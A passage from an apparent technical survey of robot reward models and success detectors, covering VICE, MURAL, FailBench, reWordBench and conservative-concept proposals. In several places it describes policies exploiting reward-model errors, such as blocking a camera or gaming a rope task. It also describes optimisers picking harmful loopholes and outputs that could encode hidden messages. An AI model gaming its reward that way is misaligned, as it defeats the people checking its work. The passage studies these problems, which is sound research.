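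An exemplar model would store each trick as a failure. Storing (10, 0) lowers the model's success probability at that point from 0.50 to 0.0002 and leaves the probability for the lid at 0.50. The correction is local, so it does no damage elsewhere but also doesn't protect against a different trick.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy. A random policy rarely reaches the states that a trained policy seeks out. The table shows the average final distance from the goal in three simulated tasks, for policies rewarded at every time step. The policy in the last column received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

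| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Crawl to a spot with a four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Push an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the four-legged robot barely moved from its starting point 3 metres from the goal. In another version of the task, which required success at only one moment, it finished an average of 3.93 metres from the goal, further away than it had started.

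VICE's classifier can reward partial progress, which may explain part of its advantage, along with fewer false positives. In two tasks, VICE beat even the true success signal, which can't produce false positives but gives a robot no guidance until it reaches the goal.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) have the robot ask a person for labels at regular intervals. Each time, the robot picks the image with the highest predicted success since its last question and asks whether it shows a success. This worked better than asking about the most uncertain cases, as active learning often does. False positives have high scores by definition, so checking the highest-scoring images is an efficient way to find them. In the mug example, the robot would ask about the image from the blocked camera first.

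The full method combines these questions with VICE. Confirmed successes join the positive examples, which helps to offset the policy's successes that VICE labels as failures. The researchers tested it on a real robot arm, with 80 success images per task, 25 to 75 questions and between one and four hours of practice. These are the success rates over ten trials:

| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE only | Questions only | Both |
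|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and the success images showed books in different slots. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. A reward for matching the average image would have favoured a blur of books in all the slots, so the classifier had evidently learned something better than a prototype in pixel space. It could still have learned a prototype in feature space, by mapping all the slots to one point.

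Both remedies work only if the policy reaches a bad state during training. If it first reaches one after the developers have stopped updating the classifier, nothing corrects that state's score.

### Success detectors for robots in 2026

Many developers now use vision-language models, which take images or video along with text, to judge whether a robot has completed a task. These models were trained on far more varied data than the small classifiers of 2019, but further training on robot failures doesn't necessarily make them more accurate on unfamiliar robots and scenes.

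Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, collected 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources and tested 13 detectors on them. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. (The test included no general-purpose model from the very top of the range in late 2026, which might do better.) Five detectors were built specifically to recognise robot failures, by fine-tuning a general model, and each did worse than the model it started from:

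| Detector | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Two of the differences are too small to mean much on their own. But Guardian's near tie depends on two sources released by its own developers, on which it beat its starting model. On the other eleven sources with both successes and failures, Guardian averaged 0.596 and its starting model averaged 0.639. Fine-tuning seems to have improved its judgement of familiar data and worsened its judgement of other data.

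If novelty lowered the score, as it lowers summed similarity, the specialised detectors would label most attempts from unfamiliar sources as failures. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B do output "failure" almost regardless of the input. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. A simpler explanation is the balance of its training data. About 80% of the attempts in RoboFAC's published test data are failures, and if its training data had a similar balance, the model may have learned that failure is the usual answer. RoboReward-8B made the opposite error on another source, labelling all 30 staged kitchen failures as successes.

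Detectors also did well when they could judge success from which object had moved, but poorly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. This is partly because the area that shows whether the task succeeded may cover only a few dozen pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first choose a region to crop to, its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. If a reward model's features omit what makes a novel outcome a failure, the model can't score that outcome correctly, whether it represents the goal as a prototype or as exemplars.

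When the evidence was ambiguous, the general models tended towards "success". One of them, Gemma-4-31B-it, ended its written reasoning about a failed stacking attempt with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another case, an apple fell on its way to a bowl, and the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. These are individual examples, but they are consistent with a detector that recognises a typical attempt and assumes the typical result.

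Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) also found in *TOPReward* that a general model could match a specialised one. They showed Qwen3-VL a video of a robot with a statement that the robot completes a given task, and used the log-probability of the answer "True" as the reward. To detect success, they combined the change in the probability of "True" relative to "False" during the video with the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video.

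In a test on 279 attempts, of which 150 had succeeded, the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored a random success higher than a random failure 93.9% of the time. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters did so 96.5% of the time, and Robometer-4B, a reward model with a success head trained on robot data, did so 93.0% of the time. This comparison is less informative than FailBench's because the Qwen models are larger than Robometer, and Robometer wasn't trained from them. The percentages also measure only ranking, so they aren't comparable with balanced accuracy.

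The general model was also more sensitive to the instruction. In a test that matched 20 videos with 20 instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the correct matches 42% of its normalised score, compared with 15% for Robometer and 5% expected by chance. But the Qwen model's performance depended heavily on how it was asked for a score. A method that had the same model write out progress estimates for shuffled frames ranked a success above a failure only 72.8% of the time.

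The two studies suggest that pretraining gives reward models features for recognizing success that carry over to new robots, and that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can replace them with features specific to that dataset. A prototype and a set of exemplars built on these narrower features would both extrapolate badly.

### Rewritten prompts and answers

Researchers can test language reward models on mildly unfamiliar text by rewriting examples without changing their meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to an existing benchmark. Some were artificial, such as wrapping the text in quotation marks, and others resembled everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, and some transformations pushed accuracy below chance. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original benchmark fell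 behind another scalar model under 18 of the 28 transformations.

To cause these errors, a transformation must affect the two answers unequally or remove a clue that the model relied on. A general penalty for unfamiliar text wouldn't explain them, because if both scores fell by the same amount, the better answer would still score higher.

One experiment identified such a clue. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. Suppose correctness is worth $c$ points and the box is worth $b$. The correct solution's lead is then

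$$c + b \ \text{ before the swap}, \qquad c - b \ \text{ after it}$$

so the ranking reverses wherever the box is worth more than correctness. A shared direction for boxed answers explains this easily. An exemplar model could make the same mistake, though, if the stored successes were boxed and similarity gave the format enough weight.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model of their own in two ways. The standard version learned to predict people's ratings. The regularised version also had to give an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ similar scores, through an extra term in the loss:

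$$\alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The table shows accuracy on the original benchmark and averaged over the transformed versions.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | Regularised, original | Regularised, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
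| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's accuracy by 4.9 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the category. In every category except safety, the other transformations lowered it much more on average. The regularised model was somewhat less accurate than the standard model on the original text but, except in safety, more accurate on the transformed text.

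Training on paraphrases mostly helped with other transformations. On reasoning, the loss from paraphrasing rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the average loss from the other transformations fell from 21.9 to 16.6. The extra term seems to have made the whole model less sensitive to surface features. If the model had only stored the paraphrases as extra examples, they should have helped most with similar text.

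Newer reward models are still sensitive to wording. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reworded the prompts but kept the responses the same. Each of its 1,097 test items has four responses in different styles. Each response is paired with a prompt that makes it the best choice, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers, and each prompt is worded three ways. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 reward models tested, at 70.0%, but it ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time.

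This is a strict test, because swapping the two worst responses counts as a change and random rankings would agree only 0.2% of the time. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, so the figures may not hold for real users. Deliberate searches find worse cases. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports paraphrases that reverse the preferences of leading reward models, though it produced these paraphrases by changing the most influential words until the preference changed.

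### Learning a narrow concept

AI safety theorists have long worried about much stranger outcomes than a reworded answer. In his essay *Magical Categories*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a proposal to teach machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make the result their goal. He warned that a powerful AI trained on photographs of smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The training data contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smiley faces, so they fit both a concept that includes such faces and one that excludes them, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalises.

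Yudkowsky's later proposal, in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, is to learn a concept that is simple but accepts as few cases as possible. (Arbital was a website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment.) The example is a person who has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | Numbers accepted |
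|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is simple but accepts numbers as far from the examples as −1 and $9^{999}$, much as a linear head accepts extreme outcomes. The last rule is as narrow as possible but only lists the examples, like an exemplar model whose similarity drops to zero at the slightest difference. Yudkowsky wants something in between, such as the second or third rule. A prototype would do badly here because the average of the four accepted numbers is 10, which breaks every rule in the table.

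If the AI in the burrito task from the first section sees only five burritos and five other objects, the simplest rule that separates them may not exclude poisoned burritos. Showing the AI a burrito poisoned with botulinum may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. None of the five burritos is poisonous, so a narrow concept that stays close to them has a better chance of excluding poisons that nobody thought to list.

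Yudkowsky adds that the concept should cover the causes of the AI's observations rather than the observations themselves, because a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical. Similarly, if the robot reproduced the exact image of a successfully placed mug, for instance by putting a photograph in front of the camera, even the narrowest concept of successful images would accept it.

Conservatism can apply to the plan as well as the result. A conservative planner would prefer to make a burrito by buying and cooking ingredients, as people do, rather than by using nanotechnology. It could also flag any unusual step for a person to check.

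A narrow concept will also reject some valid outcomes. If the person was thinking of all odd numbers, the prime rule wrongly excludes 9, 15 and every odd number above 19. In the discussion on Arbital, one reader suggested that the idea amounts to a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. The reply was that every classifier tries to avoid false positives in some sense, and that the difficulty is that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A penalty on false positives affects only the failures that developers have labelled, so it does nothing about failures they did not foresee.

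### Most burrito-like or most probably a burrito

In *To me, the most natural way*, Paul Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should hold a probability distribution over what "burrito" means and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing.

In the number example, this could lead to caution without a special rule for it. Suppose the AI gives each of the four rules a probability of 0.25. The number 13 satisfies all of them, so it belongs to the category with probability 1. The probability is 0.75 for 7, 0.5 for 9 and 0.25 for both 21 and $9^{999}$, so being extreme doesn't make a number more likely to belong. An AI choosing the safest number picks one of the original examples, or 7, 11 or 17 if it needs a new one.

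Yudkowsky replied that the two approaches might not be equivalent. Suppose the AI has seen fresh burritos labelled as good and stale ones labelled as bad. It might remove every trace of staleness and then, as a linear head does, keep going in the same direction past anything a person would call fresh. Christiano's approach would prevent this if one of the AI's hypotheses says that a burrito can be too fresh, but Yudkowsky didn't think it was obvious that one would. In the number example, the caution came entirely from the three narrower rules. An AI that had considered only "all odd numbers" would give $9^{999}$ a probability of 1.

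Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that the AI would model how people classify burritos, and then produce a strange object whose appearance makes them certain it is a burrito. Christiano had acknowledged that the method needs a good distribution over meanings, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's does too. Yudkowsky granted that considering enough hypotheses might be a way of being conservative.

Jessica Taylor's forum post *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes learning from good examples alone. An idealised learner with unlimited computing power studies good burritos and forms a distribution $b$ over possible burritos, specified down to the arrangement of their atoms. It then draws a burrito at random from $b$ and has a nanofactory print it. The distribution has the same role as the summed similarity in an exemplar model, which also needs no bad examples.

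The factory may be unable to print everything in $b$, so the AI has to draw from some other distribution $f$. Taylor measures the danger by the largest factor by which $f$ raises the probability of any burrito, expressed in bits:

$$u = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

By this definition, no burrito is more than $2^u$ times as likely under $f$ as under $b$. If $C(x) \ge 0$ is the harm that burrito $x$ does, then

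$$E_f[C] \le 2^u\, E_b[C]$$

For example, if the factory can print an eighth of natural burritos, weighted by probability, and the AI draws from those, then $u$ is 3 and the expected harm is at most eight times that of a natural burrito. But if the only printable burritos contain dangerous robots, their natural probability is tiny, so $u$ is enormous and the guarantee is useless. We can see this from $u$ before printing anything.

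The AI has to draw a burrito at random because the most probable one may be nothing like a normal burrito. According to a comment under the post, the atoms in a warm burrito can be arranged in a vast number of ways, each very improbable. The arrangements with the highest individual probability would tend to be small, cold and crystalline. A prototype defined as the peak of the distribution could therefore be one of its least typical burritos.

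The post lists several problems. Almost any new way of making burritos produces burritos that were very improbable before, so a strict limit on $u$ could paralyse the AI. The expected harm of natural burritos is also hard to bound, because even a harmless burrito might change the course of history through a long chain of accidents. And a series of burritos could be dangerous even if each one passes, because an observer with enough of them could work out $f$, which might encode a message.

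Any narrow concept is at risk under strong optimisation. Suppose a concept accepts a million equally natural burrito designs, one of which is poisonous. Choosing at random gives a one-in-a-million risk. An AI that looks for the cheapest accepted design may choose the poisonous one every time, if what makes it poisonous also makes it cheap. In Taylor's terms, always choosing the same design out of a million has a $u$ of about 20 bits, so the bound on expected harm is a million times weaker than for a random choice. Arbital acknowledges this objection and says that a conservative concept must have no loopholes if it has to withstand very powerful optimisation.

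It offers two possible defences. The AI could show people any unusual plan or result before acting, much as the robots of Singh, Yang and colleagues asked people about their highest-scoring images. This could catch an arm blocking the camera but would miss botulinum, which people can't see. The AI could also treat an outcome as suspicious if it is the only accepted one with some special property that the optimisation selected for. That rule is hard to state precisely, because every outcome the AI plans has at least the special property that the AI planned it.

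## How do reward models treat states close to the edge of success?

Most attempts by a trained robot come close to the goal without matching it exactly. For example, a peg may end up a millimetre too high, or a box slightly off its mark. Whether such an attempt earns a reward depends on how the reward model represents the goal and on how developers turn its scores into rewards.

### Acceptance regions on the shelf

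On the shelf with approved placements at 0, 1, 9 and 10 cm, suppose that any score of at least 0.3 counts as success. As with the earlier cutoff at half the highest score, the prototype model rejects all four approved placements, accepting only 3.8 to 6.2 cm. The exemplar sum accepts −1.5 to 2.5 cm and 7.5 to 11.5 cm. (A negative position is to the left of the mark.)

Adding a second prototype corrects the first result. With prototypes at 0.5 cm and 9.5 cm, the model accepts placements from −0.7 to 1.7 cm and from 8.3 to 10.7 cm, which include all four approved placements. These ranges are narrower than the exemplar model's, mainly because each prototype represents two placements but counts only once. If each prototype counts twice, the first range becomes −1.4 to 2.4 cm, almost the same as the exemplar model's.

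The edges also move with $c$, the rate at which similarity falls with distance:

| $c$ | One prototype | Two prototypes | Sum over exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 to 5.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 and 8.9 to 10.1 | −0.7 to 1.7 and 8.3 to 10.7 |
| 1 | 3.8 to 6.2 | −0.7 to 1.7 and 8.3 to 10.7 | −1.5 to 2.5 and 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 to 7.4 | −1.9 to 3.2 and 6.8 to 11.9 | −3.4 to 13.4 |

At $c = 0.5$, the exemplar model's two strips merge, so the model accepts the middle of the shelf. The single prototype accepts the approved placements only when $c$ drops to about 0.24.

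Repeated approvals move the exemplar model's edges too. At $c = 1$, the sum at 5 cm is 0.0501 when people approve each of the four placements once. If they approve each one six times, the sum rises to 0.3006, and the model starts to accept 5 cm even though nobody has approved a new placement. Dividing the sum by the number of examples prevents this, but then a success seen only once counts for less as common successes accumulate.

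*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes choosing a cutoff that accepts a desired share of successes held out from the reference examples, then measuring false positives on separate failures. Its targets are to accept at least 90% of successes and at most 2% of failures. In the shelf example, we can score each approved placement using only the other three. The lowest exemplar score is 0.368, and using it as the cutoff gives strips much like those in the table. The lowest prototype score is 0.0013, and with that cutoff the prototype model accepts everything from −1.7 to 11.7 cm.

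### Turning a score into a reward

Developers can use a goal classifier's probability directly as the reward, use its logarithm, or compare the probability with a cutoff. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier classifier methods such as VICE as rewarding the log-probability, while its own method rewards the probability itself.

The choice affects how much a borderline state is worth. Suppose a robot can either be sure of reaching a state with a success probability of 0.5, or take a gamble that is equally likely to lead to a state with a probability of 0.9 or one with a probability of 0.1.

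| Outcome | Probability | Log-probability | 1 above a cutoff of 0.85, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State scored 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |
| State scored 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| State scored 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 |
| Average for the gamble | 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.5 |

If the reward is the raw probability, the borderline state and the gamble are worth the same. Taking the logarithm favours the borderline state because it penalises very low scores heavily, while a cutoff favours the gamble because the borderline state gets no reward.

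Partial credit can also make learning easier. In simulated tasks, *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compares vision-language models trained to predict success or failure, a continuous progress score, or progress on a five-point scale. Policies trained on either learned progress score improved nearly as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on the learned success-or-failure reward did much worse.

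The true success signal was itself all-or-nothing, so the problem must come from learning it. One likely reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success changes an all-or-nothing reward by its full range, while an error of one point on a five-point scale changes the reward by a quarter of its range.

A five-point scale also gives near misses their own score. In the version that *D&A* (2026) uses to prompt its models, a final state that misses a single minor requirement gets 4, and only one that visibly meets every requirement gets 5. A model must still distinguish the two, but confusing them causes a smaller error than confusing failure with success on a binary scale.

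To teach models about near misses, Lee and colleagues mostly altered recordings of successes. They paired a video with a slightly different instruction that it did not satisfy, or cut the video off before the robot finished the task.

### What a cutoff gains and loses

*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is an early example of using a cutoff. The researchers trained a classifier on many tasks so that it could learn a new goal from five images of success. Using its predicted probability of success as the reward worked reasonably well, but the probabilities were not always reliable. The researchers therefore set the reward to 0 below a cutoff and to the predicted probability above it, and chose the cutoff by cross-validation on other tasks.

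The rule removes the reward for doubtful successes and, above the cutoff, still gives more reward when the classifier is more confident. But an attempt just below the cutoff earns no more than one far below it. A cutoff also doesn't help with failures that the classifier scores highly. In a rope-arranging task, most of the policies that did badly had exploited such errors.

The location of the edge depended on which examples the researchers generated. In a task about walking up to an object, they took success images from 70 to 90 units away and failure images from 100 units or more. No example shows whether 95 units is close enough. If distance is the only feature and the examples are spread evenly, with failures reaching out to 200 units, the average success is at 80 units and the average failure is at 150. A nearest-prototype rule puts the edge halfway between these averages, at 115, so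 it wrongly accepts failures from 100 to 115 units. A rule that compares each state with its nearest example puts the edge at 95 and classifies all the training examples correctly.

*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) still uses a cutoff. It trains robots to insert parts such as memory modules, and gives a reward of 1 when a classifier's success probability exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Each task has its own classifier, trained on about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images. An operator labels successes by holding down a button while the part is correctly in place, so the operator's judgement determines where success begins. The failure images deliberately include incomplete insertions, unevenly seated parts and, for memory modules, contact with the wrong slot.

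The strict cutoff gives the robot no reward for a half-seated module, which matters in assembly work. But it also gives no credit for progress, and PAKT makes up for this with 20 demonstrations per task and human corrections during training. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on the four tasks. All the experiments used a cutoff of 0.85, so they don't show whether another value would work better.

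The chance that an image scoring 0.85 shows a success also changes over the course of training. Suppose the scores from PAKT's classifiers are accurate probabilities for their training mix of two failures to each success. An image then scores 0.85 if it is 11.3 times as likely to appear among successes as among failures. Early in training, when perhaps one image in 100 shows a success, an image exactly at the 0.85 cutoff would have only about a 10% chance of showing one.

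Vision-language models need a cutoff for a different reason. They can answer "yes" too often when asked directly whether an attempt succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) checked one such model's direct answers against human labels for 40 robot attempts. The model answered "yes" for 23 attempts, of which 8 were failures, and missed 7 of the 22 successes. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for the word "yes" substantially reduced the false positives. But a higher cutoff can't recover the seven missed successes, because any attempt that passes it would also have received a "yes" without it.

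Setting a cutoff accurately takes more labelled attempts than many robot projects collect. *GroundedDream* (2026) uses 2,000 simulated attempts to train a classifier and 500 to calibrate its cutoff, and reports 468 correct judgements out of 500. For each real-robot task, it has only 15 attempts for calibration. If seven of those were failures and the cutoff rejected them all, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level.

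Some errors occur because a reward model gives too little weight to a relevant feature, rather than because its cutoff is badly placed. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, the robot reward model from the previous section, on drawer tasks. The published training recipe ends an attempt as soon as the success probability exceeds 0.6. That cutoff accepted 73.4% of real successes, 1.6% of failures of most kinds, and 89.4% of attempts involving the wrong object. Raising it would probably remove many real successes before it removed the wrong-object attempts, so the model needs to give more weight to which object the robot handled.

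The training labels in *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) separate success from failure more sharply than the tasks do. They mark the last frame of a successful demonstration as success and all earlier frames as failure, so two almost identical frames can have opposite labels. Some operators kept recording after the task was done, so the researchers inspected ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended.

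### Refitting the classifier with both labels

In the methods so far, the classifier gives each state a probability, and developers then decide how to use it. MURAL changes how the classifier arrives at the probability. Li and colleagues were concerned that an ordinary classifier can score a promising state near zero just because the robot has not yet reached a success, which leaves the robot with nothing to follow. They used conditional normalized maximum likelihood (CNML), which scores a state $s$ in three steps:

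1. Add $s$ to the training data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability $p_1$ that it gives to success at $s$.
2. Add $s$ as a failure instead, refit the classifier, and record the probability $p_0$ that it gives to failure at $s$.
3. Use $p_1/(p_1+p_0)$ as the score.

A flexible classifier can easily fit either label to a state far from all the training data, so $p_1$ and $p_0$ are both close to 1 and the score is close to 0.5. Near many failures, a success label is hard to fit, so $p_1$ is low and $p_0$ is high.

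The simplest case is a classifier with a separate probability for every state and no generalisation between them. Suppose the data contain $P$ successes and $N$ failures at $s$. The best-fitting probability of success is the proportion of successes, so adding one example of each kind in turn gives

$$p_1 = \frac{P+1}{P+N+1}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{N+1}{P+N+1}$$

and the score is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0} = \frac{P+1}{P+N+2}$$

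CNML gives a score of 1/2 to a state the robot has never visited. A state with $N$ failures and no successes scores $1/(N+2)$, which is 0.33 after one failure, 0.10 after eight and 0.01 after 98. An ordinary classifier of this kind would give zero after the first failure. Using the CNML score as a reward encourages the robot to try new states, but less so each time it returns to one without success.

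The formula resembles an exemplar model because each stored case at a state counts separately. It is the psychologists' ratio rule with a similarity of 1 between identical states and 0 between different ones, plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Li and colleagues also weight the training examples by their distance from the query:

$$K(x,s) = \exp\Big[-\frac{2.3}{\lambda}\,\|x-s\|\Big]$$

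where $\lambda$ is the distance at which the weight falls to 0.1. This is the exponential similarity function from the exemplar model. If the refitted classifier were just a single probability for each query, the weighted version of the calculation would give

$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{success}}+1}{S_{\text{success}}+S_{\text{failure}}+2}$$

where each $S$ is a summed similarity. On the shelf with rejected placements at 4, 5 and 6 cm, the added ones change the scores considerably:

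| Position of the box | Ordinary ratio rule | With 1 added to each sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 5 cm | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 14 cm | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 40 cm | 0.98 | 0.50 |

MURAL's classifier is no longer confident about states far from every example. It is also less confident about familiar states, though this effect shrinks as the number of examples grows. But MURAL is only partly an exemplar model, because its classifier is a neural network that can also generalise through learned features.

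Refitting a network twice for every query took 15 to 21 seconds per state in Li and colleagues' tests. To speed this up, they trained the network in advance to adapt to a new example in a single step, which cut the time to about 0.009 seconds. Their method builds on *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020), which approximated the same calculation to get more reliable uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

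MURAL outperformed VICE on all seven simulated tasks, which included mazes, a four-legged robot and a robotic hand. A novelty bonus alone doesn't explain the advantage, because results were poor when the researchers used CNML without the success examples, only as a novelty bonus added to an ordinary classifier's reward. They also scrambled a maze's coordinates so that nearby states no longer looked similar. MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, but less reliably than when it could generalise between neighbouring states.

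One maze had rewarded areas on both sides, but all five success examples came from the left. MURAL explored in both directions and found the rewards on the right, which were closer, while VICE headed left and got stuck. CNML initially gives an unfamiliar but valid outcome a score of 0.5, so the robot has a reason to try it.

Later methods kept the idea that unfamiliar states should score 0.5. In *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) used CNML to choose intermediate goals for a robot. They found that CNML's numerical errors sometimes made familiar states near the starting point, or near the border of explored areas, look unfamiliar, so they also favoured goals that take many steps to reach from the start.

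*Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, replaced the refitting with several classifier heads trained to agree on labelled states and to disagree on states drawn at random from the whole space. If one of two heads outputs 1 for an unfamiliar state and the other outputs 0, the average is 0.5. Scoring a state takes one pass through the network.

### False successes and the sensors that reveal them

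A reward model can place the edge of success sensibly and still accept near misses if its inputs don't show what went wrong. Bedi studied this in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (June 2026), using two simulated tasks for a two-armed robot: passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg. Small random changes to the object's position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi collected 500 attempts that a simple check based on the robot's joints had flagged as successful.

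The simulator's record of the objects showed that 238 of the 500 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 of the 500 peg insertions (31.8%) had actually failed. Most of the failed transfers left the cube in the wrong place, and the failed insertions left the peg near the socket but not seated in it. These rates depend on the size of the random changes and how lenient the check was, so they don't estimate how often real robots make the same mistake.

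Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false successes. One used 39 statistics of the joints' velocities, and the other used only the object's position and visible area in the final camera image. On 150 test attempts per task, the results were:

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joints | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 98.6% | 98.7% |
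| Peg insertion | Joints | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 93.8% | 99.0% |

Failed transfers changed the load on the arm, so they showed up in its motion. An improperly seated peg affected the joints' motion less, but it was usually visible on camera.

The joint detector would probably do worse on a real robot. Some of the velocity differences it relied on were about one part in a thousand, and the simulation had no sensor noise to hide them. The controller also used the peg's true position to adjust the arm, so the joint data contained information about the peg that might be missing with another controller. The study used one random seed and only these two tasks.

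If the joint data for a seated and an unseated peg are nearly the same, changing the cutoff will only trade false positives for false negatives, while adding a camera could reduce both.

### Three reasons for a middling score

Even with good sensors, a reward model may assign a success probability of 0.5 for several reasons. The state may be borderline. For example, VLAW's drawing task accepts a circle if its ends meet within a small tolerance, so a person judging a gap close to that limit might say "success" one day and "failure" the next. The state may instead be unfamiliar, so the model has no evidence either way. Or people may disagree, with some consistently accepting a gap that others consistently reject.

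The CNML formula gives the same score in all three cases:

| Reason | Labels so far | Score | Score after one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline state | 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| Unfamiliar state | None | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Disagreement among people | 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.50 | 0.495 |

One new label changes the score of an unfamiliar state a lot but barely changes the scores of other states. An exemplar model can distinguish unfamiliar states from the others without a new label if it reports its two summed similarities as well as their ratio, because both sums are close to zero for an unfamiliar state. A model with two prototypes doesn't record how many examples each one summarises, so its developers would have to store the counts separately.

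*Diversify & Conquer* trains its classifier heads to disagree about new states, so their disagreement is evidence that a state is unfamiliar, not that people would disagree about it.

Developers can't tell a borderline state from disagreement between labellers unless the dataset records who gave each label. Suppose ten people each judge the same circle ten times, without recognising it, and "success" gets 50 of the 100 votes. If each person says "success" about five times, the circle is borderline. If five people say it every time and the other five never do, they have different standards.

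If a state is unfamiliar, the robot can ask for a label. If it is borderline, more labels will mostly confirm the 0.5 estimate, so developers can give half the reward or define the tolerance more precisely. If people disagree, developers can choose whose standard applies or train a model that represents different users separately, as PAL does for users who prefer summaries of different lengths.

MURAL's training method creates another ambiguity because, like VICE's, it labels the robot's own successes as failures. If the robot reaches a successful state so often that the training data contain as many visits to it as success examples, then $P = N$ and the score is exactly 0.5. A successful state that the robot reaches reliably can therefore get the same score as a state it has never seen.
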